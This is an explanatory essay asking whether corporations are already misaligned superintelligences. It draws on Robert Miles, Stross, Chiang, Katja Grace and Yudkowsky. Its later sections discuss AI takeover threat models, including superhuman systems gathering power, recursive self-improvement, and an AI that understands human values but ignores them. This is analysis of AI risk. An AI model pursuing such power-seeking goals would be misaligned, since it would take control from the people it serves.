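# Are corporations already superintelligences? The analogy and Robert Miles's reply

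## The claim and the people who make it

Some technology writers describe the corporation as an artificial intelligence that already exists. A corporation is an organisation of people that the law treats as one person. It can own property, sign contracts and sue, and it can outlive its members. The comparison comes up mostly in arguments about the dangers of advanced AI. When people warn that a very capable machine might pursue goals nobody intended, others often reply that the world has lived with such things for centuries in the form of corporations.

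In its strong form the reply is that companies are misaligned superintelligences. A superintelligence is a system that far outperforms the best humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, not only in one field. A system is misaligned when it pursues goals that differ from those of the people affected. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, lays the argument out before answering it in *Why Not Just: Think of AGI Like a Corporation?* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is software able to reason and act across the whole range of tasks that people can do). His version comes to this:

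1. Corporations are agents: they make decisions and act to achieve goals.
2. They are generally intelligent.
3. They outperform any individual human at cognitive tasks.
4. Their goals, such as profit or shareholder value, differ from humanity's.
5. Therefore misaligned superintelligences already exist.

### How good are the premises?

In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, the computer scientist Kuipers (2012) makes the most careful case that corporations are agents. He starts from a leading AI textbook's definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. He thinks large companies qualify. A company keeps some of its knowledge in databases and memos and most in its employees' heads. It draws inferences through set business processes, or by having colleagues check one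 person's proposal against the company's goals. It can also act against its most powerful member. Apple fired its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which Kuipers takes to show that Apple and Jobs were not the same agent. He grants that a tiny company has no agency apart from its creators'.

Futurismic's *Aliens among us* (2010) quotes the economist Paul Krugman, who saw "kleptocrats run wild" rather than hive minds in the firms at the centre of the financial crisis, including Lehman and AIG. In his account, individuals used the corporate form to enrich themselves and often brought the company down. This is a real problem for the view that companies are single-minded. It is a weaker objection to the view that they are agents at all, because that argument needs only some large companies to work as Kuipers describes, which could be true even if insiders looted Lehman.

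General intelligence is easier. Companies consist of people, so, as Miles says, they have whatever general abilities people have.

The main problem is the claim that corporations outperform individuals. They do at some tasks. SpaceX, for example, designs better rockets than any single engineer could, and is plainly superhuman in that field. But a superintelligence has to outperform the best humans at nearly all tasks, so somebody would have to show that companies also excel at conversation, strategy and invention. Kuipers himself thinks they lack imagination, citing the poor reputation of design by committee, and Miles's verdict on whether they are superintelligent is "kinda".

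In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. He excludes companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and because they do many things much worse than a single human brain does. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

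His 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives defenders of the analogy more support. It distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, summarised in *Superintelligence 5*, a guide for an online reading group. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence combines very many smaller minds and is best at work that divides into parts. A quality superintelligence thinks better thoughts, of kinds that humans cannot manage in practice. A corporation is an obvious candidate for the collective form. But Bostrom requires a superintelligence to vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains, and existing companies can hardly meet that standard because they are among the current systems.

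Phil Goetz's LessWrong post *The UFAI among us*, whose title abbreviates "unfriendly AI", argues that corporate values closely resemble human ones. Companies prize loyalty, alliances, status, resources and independence much as people do, and Goetz suspects that competition produces such values in anything of roughly human intelligence. But a company doesn't simply adopt its employees' goals. Joe, who works for Apple, wants more money for Joe, while Apple wants more money for Apple. Agents with similar values can therefore have different goals, and if each wants more for itself, they may well be rivals. In the comments, Goetz accepted that corporations with humanlike values would treat humans roughly as humans treat cattle. He also said he had used "UFAI" more for emotional impact than because he thought it accurate.

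A variant of the claim treats the market, rather than the company, as the superintelligence. Quiet Babylon's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* describes a whole marketplace of profit-maximising firms. Scott Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, includes other systems too, with evolution optimising for reproductive fitness, capitalism for money and politics for electability. Unlike a company, whose board can form a plan, change it or answer for it in court, a market has no decision-maker. Firms that make money grow and the others disappear, and the result can look purposeful although nobody chose it. Krugman's objection is much weaker against this version, which hardly depends on the motives of particular executives. But a market is much harder to describe as an agent, because it has no decision-maker to foresee a regulator's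 next move and plan around it, and that ability is a large part of what people fear from a superintelligence.

### Stross and the slow AIs

The science fiction writers Charles Stross and Ted Chiang published the best-known versions of the comparison, both in December 2017. Norbert Wiener had already made it in the 1950s in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, which counts corporations, armies and bureaus among the "machines of flesh and blood". Wiener thought they were as deadly as metal machines to anyone who hands them decisions without asking the right questions. He illustrated the danger with the story of the monkey's paw, in which a father wishes for a hundred pounds and receives it as compensation for his son's death.

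Stross made an earlier version of the claim in a 2010 blog post, "Invaders from Mars". It describes corporations as hive organisms that seek growth and profit and avoid pain, which means lawsuits, prosecution and a falling share price. Frase (2010), in *Marx's Theory of Alien Nation*, reads the post as explaining that voters feel powerless because companies first won legal personhood and then captured the democratic process.

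The 2017 version is *Dude, you broke the future!*, a keynote to the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Leipzig. Stross (2017) dates the development of artificial intelligence to between 1553 and 1844. He means "the very old, very slow AIs we call corporations", artificial agents that act at the speed of human institutions. The first English joint-stock company probably explains the 1553 date. In 1844 the Joint Stock Companies Act let people in Britain register a company for a fee. Stross explained on stage that they had previously needed a royal charter or an act of Parliament.

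Stross classes companies with software for partly legal and partly biological reasons. The law makes companies persons, and they have goals and act on them. They also eat one another and die, and their lifespans have shortened. By his figures, a typical company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, lasted sixty years in the 1950s and under twenty by 2017. Employees are replaceable, like cells in a body, and so are chief executives who damage the firm. His example, recent at the time, was the film producer Harvey Weinstein.

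Elon Musk had been warning about the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because that is its only goal. Stross thinks Musk should look at his own companies. He calls Tesla a battery maximizer, because an electric car is a battery with wheels and seats, and says that SpaceX maximizes payload to orbit and SolarCity maximizes solar panels. The underlying design of all three, he says, maximizes returns to shareholders, even if the companies overheat the planet.

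Stross argues that companies with different products share a common goal because of instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different final goals to seek the same means, such as money, power and survival. A brewer and a life insurer want different things, but either will fail or be taken over by a larger company if it has no revenue, so every company pursues revenue. This seems right as far as it goes, but it doesn't fit well with the comparison to a paperclip maximizer. Stross calls revenue an instrumental goal, as vital to a company as breathing is to a mammal, and also calls it the companies' implicit paperclip goal. But mammals breathe only as much as they need to, while a paperclip maximizer never has enough paperclips. Whether real companies maximise revenue is a disputed question of fact, and Stross concedes that they have several agendas at once, including the desires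 of whoever is in charge, which makes them quite unlike a maximizer.

Stross also agrees with Cory Doctorow, another science fiction writer, who argues that the internet companies matured just as financial deregulation was making growth the greatest corporate virtue, helped by a false belief that directors owe shareholders profit above everything else. If Doctorow is right, some of the single-mindedness Stross describes comes from the policy of that period rather than from the corporate form, and legislators could presumably change it.

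Stross's biggest example is a group of industries. He says the car industry is not a pure maximizer by itself, but when he adds oil, road building and accident insurance, he sees the outline of a paperclip-maximising ecosystem that kills about one and a quarter million people a year on the roads as a side effect of selling cars. No board runs that ecosystem, so his argument has moved from the corporation to the market. The firing of a chief executive is decent evidence that a company is an agent, but it is no evidence that the road economy is one.

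Governments can restrain all this through regulation, and Stross gives it credit. Cars had no standard seat belts in the 1950s and no crumple zones in the 1970s, and the law helped to change that. But he says regulation can fail through regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the body that supervises it. Regulators of a complex technology have to hire people who understand it, and most of those people are industry insiders. Stross's example is Ajit Pai, a former lawyer for the telecoms company Verizon who, as head of the American communications regulator, had just voted to scrap the rules on net neutrality. Regulation can also fail through regulatory lag. The European requirement that websites warn visitors about cookies might have done some good in the mid-1990s, but it arrived in 2011, when sites already had other ways to track people. Uber had been in business for eight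 years when the European Court of Justice ruled that it was a taxi service.

These are failures against opponents that move at human speed. Stross expects law to cope even worse with what he calls true AIs, because they will change too fast for human processes to keep up. His argument therefore gives more reason to worry about fast software, and little support to people who cite corporations to dismiss the danger of AI. He does reject the singularity, the idea that self-improving AI will carry humanity into a new era, and in 2017 he saw little sign of human-like, self-directed machines. But he calls corporations AIs, never superintelligences.

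### Chiang, Alexander and the charge of projection

Chiang's (2017) BuzzFeed News essay, *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, also begins with Musk, retelling his story of an AI whose job is to pick strawberries. The AI redesigns itself to pick more and eventually destroys civilisation to cover the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang says that most people find this absurd, but that technologists take it seriously because they already know organisations that behave this way. A startup, in his account, would love to grow exponentially, wipe out its competitors and gain a monopoly.

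The essay centres on insight, a term from psychology for recognising one's own condition. Chiang uses it more broadly for the ability to step back and ask whether one's present course is a good idea. He used to find it odd that the AIs in doomsday stories could solve problems no human could and yet could not do this. Then he realised that machines without insight already surround us and "we just call them corporations". He accepts that people run companies and can presumably reflect, but he argues that capitalism does not reward them for it and leads them to replace their own judgement with the market's.

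Chiang concludes that Musk and Bill Gates assume a superintelligence would stop at nothing because that was their own attitude in business. Silicon Valley, he writes, has created "a devil in their own image". He finds it ironic that people want to make future AIs "friendly" when society did nothing to align Facebook or Amazon with the public good. He wants companies to wake up and rethink how they practise capitalism, without giving it up.

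Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, answered in January 2018. He accepts the resemblance, explaining that companies and future superintelligences are both non-human optimisers and so will have things in common. But he rejects the step from "AI as people fear it resembles capitalism" to "the fear is unfounded". People call the Pentagon budget a black hole, and no astronomer treats that as evidence about black holes. The inference is odder still when the resemblance comes from a shared mechanism, as if someone concluded that nobody will ever build a fusion plant because it would resemble a star.

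He criticizes the psychological explanation just as strongly. He says a determined person can find projection anywhere, and he illustrates this with a mock theory in which physicists believed in chain reactions because they were living through one. He also denies that the worry began in Silicon Valley. He says it came from Bostrom at Oxford and from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an independent theorist of AI risk, and that philosophers and scientists such as David Chalmers and Stephen Hawking endorsed it before the billionaires did. This history rules out projection as the origin of the idea. Billionaires may still have found the idea easy to believe because of how they had run their companies, but that has no bearing on whether it is correct.

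Several of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point. One, who posts as komponisto, wrote that Chiang was really arguing that capitalism is dangerous for the same kinds of reasons that tech billionaires think AI is dangerous. On that reading, the essay contains no argument against AI risk for Alexander to refute. The commenters are right about Chiang's main purpose, and TIME has since described him as one of the sharpest critics of AI and of the corporations behind it. But the essay also makes claims about AI that Alexander was entitled to object to. Chiang grants that the doomsayers are probably sincere but says this doesn't mean their fears reflect a real threat, and he calls superintelligence so poorly defined that one could imagine it taking almost any form.

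Chiang's argument about insight is the weakest part of his case, because his own account of companies counts against it. He thinks a superintelligent AI ought to realise that covering the planet in strawberries is in nobody's interest. Yet in his account a company is full of people who can see what it is doing, and it carries on because nothing rewards them for stopping it. Alexander says the same of Facebook, which in a sense "knows" that people value friendships offline, since its staff know it, but has no incentive to use the knowledge. If companies are a guide to AI here, they suggest that a system can understand human values well and still not act on them, which is very close to what the people Chiang is criticising have been saying.

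### Three conclusions from one comparison

Miles finds that people who accept the analogy disagree about what follows from it, mostly along political lines. Some conclude that corporations are a clear threat to human values and need much tighter control, or abolition. That conclusion doesn't depend on corporations being superintelligent, since a powerful organisation with the wrong goals may need restraining however clever it is. Kuipers reaches a mild form of it. He compares the worst outcome for humans to the position of the dairy cow, subjugated but not extinct, and hopes that companies can still become responsible members of society. Yudkowsky objected to the whole line of thought in a comment under Goetz's post. He complained that it diverts effort from a neglected catastrophic risk to a cause that already has millions of supporters, and that people who call corporations superintelligences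 never seem to say the same of governments or religions. The second complaint doesn't apply to Kuipers, who puts governments, churches and unions in the same category as companies.

Others argue that there is no need to worry about AI, because corporations are misaligned superintelligences and have helped to make humanity far richer over two centuries, with fairly minor side effects. Another LessWrong post states a conclusion of this kind in its title, *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*. One commenter objected that organisations are very unlike potential AIs and suffer from severely diminishing returns, and another answered that organisations rule the world anyway. The argument depends on companies being about as capable as the AI people worry about. If companies are much weaker, their record shows mainly that people can live with something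 much weaker than that AI. Chiang and Kuipers don't fit Miles's division neatly, because both worry about corporations and play down the danger from AI, but not because they think corporations have turned out well.

The remaining group notices that societies control corporations well enough to get useful work out of them "without literally killing everyone", and hopes to learn from this how to control an AI. Stross's talk is close to this position, since he studies the history of the company for lessons about newer machines, although the lessons he finds are mostly about how control fails. Miles addresses this group and leaves the other two to argue with each other. To simplify the problem, he assumes that corporations do not use AI.

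## Miles's argument that corporations are only partly superintelligent

Miles released his video shortly before Christmas 2018; Christopher was already discussing it on 24 December in the forum thread *The insanity of trying to make safe AGI* (2017). Early in the video, Miles grants that corporations are generally intelligent agents, with one qualification about their goals. Economists often model people as agents who want to maximise their money, which is useful even though people want other things too. Miles thinks the profit-maximising corporation is a similar simplification, though a more accurate one, so a company's actual goals may differ from its stated ones. He promises to return to this and spends the rest of the video on whether corporations are superintelligent.

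### Rockets and calculators

Miles compares SpaceX's skill at designing rockets with a calculator's skill at arithmetic. Both are superhuman, but only in one field.

Companies get their advantage in rocket design mainly from specialisation. One engineer knows engines, another aerodynamics, another structures. Together they cover far more subjects than any one person could, but in each subject the team is no better than its best specialist. Miles expects a software superintelligence to have both more breadth than any person and more ability than the best specialists.

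How well Miles's distinction works depends on what counts as a task. A company is about as good at engine design as its best engine designer, but by combining many people's skills it can design a whole rocket, which no individual could do. Miles relies on this himself when he calls SpaceX superhuman at rocket design. His distinction is more convincing for problems that people cannot divide up. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, grants that companies can design every part of a smartphone but says that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity, where Einstein succeeded. Nobody can test this, but it seems a good guess.

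### Strategy games

Miles's example of a task that doesn't divide well is StarCraft, a real-time war game that he chose because people could still beat software at it. A company that had to win at StarCraft would hire the best players it could find and play about as well as they do. Giving several decent players joint control of one army wouldn't help, because a single very good player would still beat them.

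Miles's choice of StarCraft soon became dated. In January 2019 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced that its program AlphaStar had beaten two professional players at the game, each by five games to nil. This doesn't weaken his argument, because he was using StarCraft to show what groups of people can't do. If anything it supports him, since the software improved through training, whereas a company could only have hired better players.

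Miles also cites Kasparov versus the World, a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov played White and more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries voted online on Black's moves. The move with the most votes was played. Four players aged 14 to 19 advised the voters, and Krush and Regan (1999) explain in *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* that Kasparov had apparently suggested using juniors. Kasparov won after 62 moves, played at about one a day over four months. Eliezer Yudkowsky uses similar game examples when he compares corporations with superintelligences.

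But the game was close. Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into any other, and according to *The Kasparov-World Queen Endgame*, an analysis of the final phase, the World could still have drawn on move 54. He also read the World's public discussion board throughout the game. The World had help from chess programs, although those of 1999 were poor at the kind of endgame that decided the result.

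The World played so well partly because it had a leader. Irina Krush, who was fifteen, combined suggestions from the discussion board and from Russian grandmasters into one constantly updated analysis. The voters followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th. This fits Miles's remark that companies that outsmart their competitors usually do so because a few unusually clever people make the decisions.

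Later crowds have done better. *The World*, a page on the chess site Chessgames, records that over 2,500 members of the site beat Arno Nickel in January 2007. Nickel is a grandmaster of correspondence chess, in which players have days to think about each move. The members then beat Yury Shulman that July and Gert Jan Timmerman, a former correspondence world champion, in 2008. Chess Life (2011) also reports draws with another former correspondence champion, Mikhail Umansky, and with Natalia Pogonina. Correspondence players often analyse with chess programs, so software may explain some of the crowd's success.

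In 2025 Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, drew a six-and-a-half-week game against a crowd of about 143,000 (Michigan Public, 2025). They played a variant that randomises the starting positions of the back-row pieces, and five coaches helped the crowd. The crowd nearly lost early on. On move five, 35% voted for a move that would have given away a piece, and a sound move won by only 700 votes (TarjeiJS, *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*). Other crowds have lost: Viswanathan Anand beat around 70,000 people in 2024, and Carlsen beat a Norwegian crowd in 2014 (Paul, *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*).

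So Miles overstates his case if he means that one excellent player will always beat a team. With days to discuss each move, a well-organised team can compete with a champion, and companies often have days or weeks for their big decisions. But his argument depends only on the weaker claim that a team can't combine its members' intelligence to play far above the best human level. None of these games refutes that, because a draw with Carlsen shows only that a team can play at roughly his level.

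### The best of a thousand ideas

Even when a task can't be divided, everyone on a team can suggest an idea and the team can keep the best one. To estimate how much this helps, Miles built a toy model and simulated it a hundred million times. In the model, everyone on the team is equally able and offers one idea. The quality of each idea follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so about two thirds of ideas fall between 80 and 120.

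The average can also be worked out directly:

expected quality of the best idea = 100 + 20 × m(n)

Here n is the size of the team, and m(n) is the expected value of the largest of n independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The value of m(n) is 0.56 for two people, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand.

Miles's figures don't match the settings he describes. He reports about 107 for two people, 125 for a hundred and 135 for a thousand, while the formula gives 111, 150 and 165. His figures would fit a standard deviation of about 11, so he may have run the simulation with a different value from the one he states. He leaves the case of seven billion people to the viewer, and the formula gives about 228.

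| Team size | Miles's figure | Formula, independent ideas | Formula, correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 107 | 111 | 106 |
| 100 | about 125 | 150 | 127 |
| 1,000 | about 135 | 165 | 136 |
| 7 billion | none given | 228 | 170 |

Miles's main conclusion still holds after the correction. The first hundred people raise the best idea's score by 50 points, and the next nine hundred add only 15. Reaching 200, twice the hundred-person team's gain, would take about two million people. Miles is also right that a thousand-person team is superhuman in a sense, because its best idea scores below about 152 only one time in a hundred, while an individual beats that score only about once in two hundred attempts. The model doesn't show how much a point is worth. If only the best product sells, or only the best bid wins, a small lead could matter a great deal.

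Miles says the model flatters corporations because it treats people's ideas as independent. Colleagues with the same training and the same information will tend to suggest the same things. Suppose the correlation between any two people's ideas is ρ. Each score then has a part that everyone shares and a part that belongs to the individual, and choosing the best idea exploits only the individual part. The formula becomes:

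expected quality of the best idea = 100 + 20 × √(1 − ρ) × m(n)

With a correlation of 0.7, the multiplier falls from 20 to about 11, which happens to be the standard deviation that fits Miles's figures. His figures are therefore about right for a team of people who think fairly alike, though they are wrong for the team he describes. With a correlation of 0.9, a thousand people only just exceed 120.

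He also concludes that the team will never think of an idea that no human could think of. This doesn't follow from the model. A normal curve has no upper limit, so a large enough team would eventually come up with an idea of any quality. The conclusion needs the extra assumption that human minds have a ceiling. That assumption is plausible, and dropping it would hardly help companies in practice, since they would need something like 10²³ people to expect a single idea of quality 300. But Miles's contrast between a limited team and an "unlimited" AGI depends on it.

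The model is also unfair to companies because each person makes one suggestion and the team keeps only the best, whereas real colleagues criticise and combine each other's ideas. Krush's analysis developed this way, with many people adding to it and finding flaws. A group working like this can reach an idea that none of its members would have had alone, although a person still has to contribute each step. How far this raises the limit is an empirical question, and the simulation doesn't measure it.

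### Recognising a good idea

Somebody also has to recognise which suggestion is best. Judging is often easier than inventing, and machine learning depends on this. It is hard to write a program that tells cats from dogs, but easy to test one on a set of pictures. Miles's counterexample is rocket design. Anyone can see that a design is bad when the rocket explodes, but that is a very expensive test. Spotting the fault in the blueprints takes much the same skills as designing a rocket that works. He infers that the judgement of the people at the top limits how good a corporation's strategy can be.

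In the 1999 chess game, the team twice rejected the right move after someone had suggested it. On move 34, the match commentator, Daniel King, relayed the idea of a defensive bishop retreat. Kasparov said afterwards that he couldn't have broken through against it, but all four analysts and the voters preferred a more active move. On move 54, one of the analysts, Étienne Bacrot, recommended a queen move that would have drawn. The voters instead followed Krush, whose advice had served them well for most of the game, and her move lost.

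Miles's example is move 37 from the second game of the 2016 match between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol. A professional commentator thought the move was a mistake, but it more or less won AlphaGo the game. Miles argues that a corporation playing Go would never have made the move, and that even if an employee had suggested it, the experts in charge would have turned it down.

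That is probably right about the moment of decision, but people caught up faster than the example implies. Fan Hui, a professional who had worked with the AlphaGo team, called the move beautiful during the game. Over the next few years, professionals studied the programs' games and adopted ideas their teachers had warned them against, such as invading a corner at its 3-3 point very early. People could recognise these ideas as good once they had seen the programs win with them.

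So the limit restricts a company most when it must decide before it has any results. Go players can easily test an odd move by playing it many times. A company can do something similar with a website design, but much less easily with a rocket or a merger. Managers can also trust a person's record instead of judging each idea themselves, which lets a company use ideas that its chief executive doesn't understand. But somebody has to build up that record first, and as the World found on move 54, a good record doesn't guarantee that the next idea will be good. Miles's "never" is too strong for a company that can experiment. It is more defensible to claim that companies will be slow to adopt ideas far beyond their own experts, and will miss many of them.

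### Throughput and latency

Speed is the last way a corporation might be superhuman, and it too depends on whether people can divide the work. Ten people can add up a thousand numbers by taking a hundred each and then adding their totals. They can't split up a simulation of a thousand seconds this way, because whoever works out the second hundred seconds has to know how the first hundred ended. Most real tasks include both kinds of work.

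If even a small part of a task has to happen in sequence, there is a surprisingly low limit to how much adding workers can speed it up. Suppose a tenth of a task has to happen in sequence and N workers can share the rest perfectly. They finish 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/N) times as fast as one worker. Ten workers are about 5.3 times as fast and a hundred are about 9.2 times as fast, but no number of workers can be more than ten times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. It overestimates how much companies gain from adding workers, because it leaves out the time people spend in meetings.

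Miles then distinguishes two meanings of speed. Throughput is how much work a system completes in a given time, and latency is how long it takes to finish one item. He compares sending a large file over a dial-up line with posting a disk. The dial-up line has low latency, since the first piece of the file arrives almost at once, but its throughput is tiny. A 56-kilobit line would need about four and a half years to send a terabyte. A disk in the post might take two days to arrive, but it delivers the whole terabyte at once.

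Miles compares corporations to the disk because they get through far more work than any person could but are slow to react. He argues that they are slow because a system can't have lower latency than its slowest component, and corporations consist of people. This holds only for components that the work has to pass through. A company that lets one employee decide alone will react as fast as that employee, but no faster. Ordinary software avoids the limit for narrow tasks. For example, a trading firm's program can respond to a price within microseconds, but people had to choose its rules beforehand. For general thinking, the limit holds for any company made of people. AISafety.info notes that no number of people working together will write an operating system in one minute.

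Miles thinks this slowness is a large part of why societies can control corporations, since even governments sometimes move fast enough to deal with them. But Stross's example of Uber shows that a slow company can still outpace a slower regulator. Protection depends on how fast the company is relative to whoever supervises it, and the difference is fairly small when both consist of human beings. A software superintelligence could combine high throughput with very low latency, and Miles says nobody has ever dealt with a general intelligence like that.

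Miles therefore concludes that corporations are "kinda" superintelligent, since they are somewhat above human level in some ways and somewhat below it in others. By the usual definition, that means they are not superintelligences. He ends the video by promising to discuss misalignment in the next one, but he does not appear to have made it. His remark that a company's stated goals may not be its real ones is therefore most of what he has said about corporate misalignment.

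## Why corporations have not taken over, and what that shows about AI

Many corporations have goals that conflict with the public's, yet none has destroyed humanity or come close. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, uses this record to test the standard case for fearing AI. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) (x-risk is short for existential risk, such as human extinction), she reduces that case to three steps:

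1. If people build superhuman AI systems, each one is likely to be goal-directed, because systems that pursue goals are useful and because training may produce them by accident.
2. The outcomes those systems want will probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe, because safe goals are hard to find and hard to give to a machine.
3. Such systems could take control of the future from humans, either quickly or by gradually gathering power and resources.

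Grace then replaces "AI" with "corporation". Companies pursue goals because their owners want results. Maximising revenue isn't humanity's goal, and a company that pursued it usefully for a while could later turn its influence against society. By the same reasoning, corporations would leave the future about as good as an empty universe, which hardly anyone believes. She accepts that companies cause real problems. Perhaps they are survivable because they consist of humans, aren't clever enough, or don't pursue their goals coherently. If so, she says, the argument about AI has to mention these differences, so that it applies to AI and not to companies.

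The substitution isn't perfect. The second step rests partly on the claim that machine learning may give a system goals its developers never intended, and nobody trains a company that way. The third step relies on "far greater intelligence", which companies don't have. But Grace defines a superhuman system as one somewhat more capable than the most capable human, and a large company arguably meets that definition at many tasks. If that much ability hasn't been enough for companies to take over, people who fear AI need to say how much more a takeover would require.

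Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein, two AI safety researchers, tried to do so in a reply to Grace. They expect people to keep building more capable systems, because some things people want are very hard to achieve and competition makes them harder. Winning an election, for example, takes more skill if the other party also has an AI placing its advertisements. They expect that some system will eventually be able to overpower humanity. They say companies have no clear way of becoming that capable, because a company contains relatively few people, who only partly share its goals and have difficulty coordinating.

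The better explanation for why corporations have not taken over is that they can't keep becoming more capable. Their small size relative to the population is a weaker explanation, since small groups have often ruled large populations. Walmart, the largest private employer, employs about one person in four thousand worldwide.

### Efficient prices and inefficient companies

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* compares companies with a list of abilities that an advanced AI might have. He wrote it in the mid-2010s for Arbital, a reference site on AI safety and mathematics. Companies get several of these abilities from their staff, including the ability to deceive people. But they lack efficiency, which Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines in two special senses.

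An agent is epistemically efficient if no observer can predict the direction of its errors of estimate. It needn't know how many hydrogen atoms there are in a star, but nobody should be able to predict that its guess will be ten per cent too high, because the agent would already have used any good reason for that prediction to correct its guess. A company that nearly always misses its launch dates is not epistemically efficient, because outsiders can predict that the next date it announces will also be too early.

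An agent is instrumentally efficient, relative to an observer, if it always chooses a strategy that serves its goals at least as well as any the observer can think of. A casual chess player should assume this of a strong chess program. If the program's move looks like a blunder, the player has missed something. Nobody assumes this of companies. When a company makes a puzzling acquisition, people reasonably suspect a mistake, and they are often right.

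A company's share price can pass the epistemic test even when the company fails both. Arbital gives the example of a share price that jumps when a company fires its chief executive, after years in which investors knew that he was a mistake. It may look as if the price was wrong all that time, but it needn't have been. Suppose the company is worth $80 million under him and would be worth $100 million under somebody else, and investors see a one-in-ten chance that the board will fire him this year. Ignoring interest and risk, the shares should be worth

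0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 80 = $82 million.

If the board fires him, they gain $18 million, and if it keeps him, they lose $2 million. The average gain is 0.1 × 18 − 0.9 × 2 = 0, so a trader has no predictable error to exploit, even though everybody can see that the company is making a mistake.

Yudkowsky says the mistake persists because investors can't make money by correcting it. That is slightly too strong, since an investor can buy enough shares to force out the chief executive. But this is expensive and the other shareholders get much of the benefit, so many mistakes go uncorrected.

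The market for heavily traded shares is the best evidence for the version of the analogy in which the market, rather than the company, is the superintelligence. Over short periods, it comes closer to epistemic efficiency than any company does, because traders can profit by correcting its errors. But a price is only an estimate, and nobody knows how to spend $100 million on a market so that it designs a nuclear reactor at least as good as any a human could propose. At most, a market could help people choose among designs they already have. Traders could bet on what a company will be worth if it adopts a particular plan, with the bets cancelled if it doesn't, and the company could adopt the plan under which they expect it to be worth most. Few companies even let their staff bet on sales or deadlines.

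One commenter on the Arbital page objects that efficiency is the wrong threshold, because a system that is smarter than humans in some ways could be dangerous while still making mistakes that humans can spot. This seems right. Companies' inefficiency is a good reason not to call them superintelligences, but it helps explain why people have survived them only to the extent that outsiders can often see a company's mistakes and guess its plans. That is a fact about companies, whereas the claim that AI will become efficient across all of real life is a prediction.

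### Organisations that improve themselves

In a LessWrong post about not being worried about the singularity, Sebastian Benthall argues that organisations already improve their own intelligence by raising money, buying computers, hiring analysts and funding AI research. He counts an organisation's computers as part of it, so the size of the human skull doesn't limit its thinking. For example, programmers who improve their bug-tracking software will fix later bugs faster, including bugs in that software. None of this has caused an intelligence explosion, and Benthall worries more about existing organisations than about a future machine.

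Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, a non-profit working on AI risk, disagreed. He defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of circumstances. He argued that organisations aren't usually the best at composing novels or proving theorems, and that an AI could have a brain the size of a warehouse. Benthall answered that an organisation needs only the skills its goals require, and can hire a flute player if it needs one. This is a fair reply about the range of an organisation's skills but not their level, because Miles's point about hiring StarCraft players also applies to flute players.

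By the end of the discussion, both sides accepted that organisations improve themselves and disagreed about how far the process can go. A simple model shows why this matters so much. Suppose each improvement makes possible a further improvement k times as large. An initial improvement of size 1 then leads to a total of

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k), if k is less than 1.

The total is 2 when k is 0.5 and 10 when k is 0.9, and it grows without limit when k is 1 or more. For companies, k seems to stay well below 1. The physicists Geoffrey West and Luís Bettencourt studied more than 23,000 listed companies and found that profit per employee falls as companies grow, which West attributes to bureaucracy. This is only indirect evidence, because a company can grow without getting cleverer.

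Yudkowsky argues on Arbital that a company's intelligence consists almost entirely of its people, and it can't redesign them. It can train and reorganise them, but ambitious attempts tend to add rules and meetings rather than improve people's brains. An AI might rewrite its own algorithms. It might also enlarge a single mind, whereas a company has to hire more people and get them to communicate.

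The economist Robin Hanson pressed Yudkowsky on this in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He imagined a company called UberTool that would use its tools to improve its tools, keep the results to itself, and become able to dominate most industries. He asked what evidence would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. His real example was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory invented the computer mouse in the 1960s while building tools to speed up its own work, but didn't take over anything. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had not changed the researchers' brains.

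So Engelbart's case is good evidence about companies but weak evidence about software that can improve its own ability to think. It is a fact that companies can't redesign their employees and that programmers can copy and rewrite software. It is a prediction that k would stay above 1 long enough for such software to leave everyone else behind. As Grace points out, technology has always helped to improve technology, and this kind of feedback can be slow.

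### What companies want

Companies may all need revenue, as Stross argues, but the people who make their decisions have other interests. An executive may reject a profitable plan because it could put him in prison, or fail to respond to a competitor because he is lazy. Economists call it the principal-agent problem when owners hire someone to act for them and that person wants different things. This conflict makes companies less single-minded, though not necessarily kinder, since an executive's private interests can also lead him to take risks the owners would have refused.

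Grace thinks AI systems might be equally half-hearted. A system could behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, making plans and forecasts without ever considering whether to manipulate everybody's brain to sell more groceries. Even an agent that did consider it might decide against it. Grace would like some good romance, and ruling the universe would probably help, but it would take far too much effort. Similarly, overthrowing a government would cost most companies more than they could earn from it. But that depends on how hard a takeover is, so companies may behave moderately partly because they are weak. A much more capable agent with the same goals could decide that a takeover was worthwhile.

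Companies also consist of people who don't want to die. Yudkowsky writes on Arbital that tobacco companies have treated the outside world psychopathically, but even their staff might balk at being turned into paperclips. He can imagine a board manoeuvring itself into pressing a button that would turn everyone into paperclips, including the directors, but companies rarely act against the personal interests of all their executives, employees and shareholders at once.

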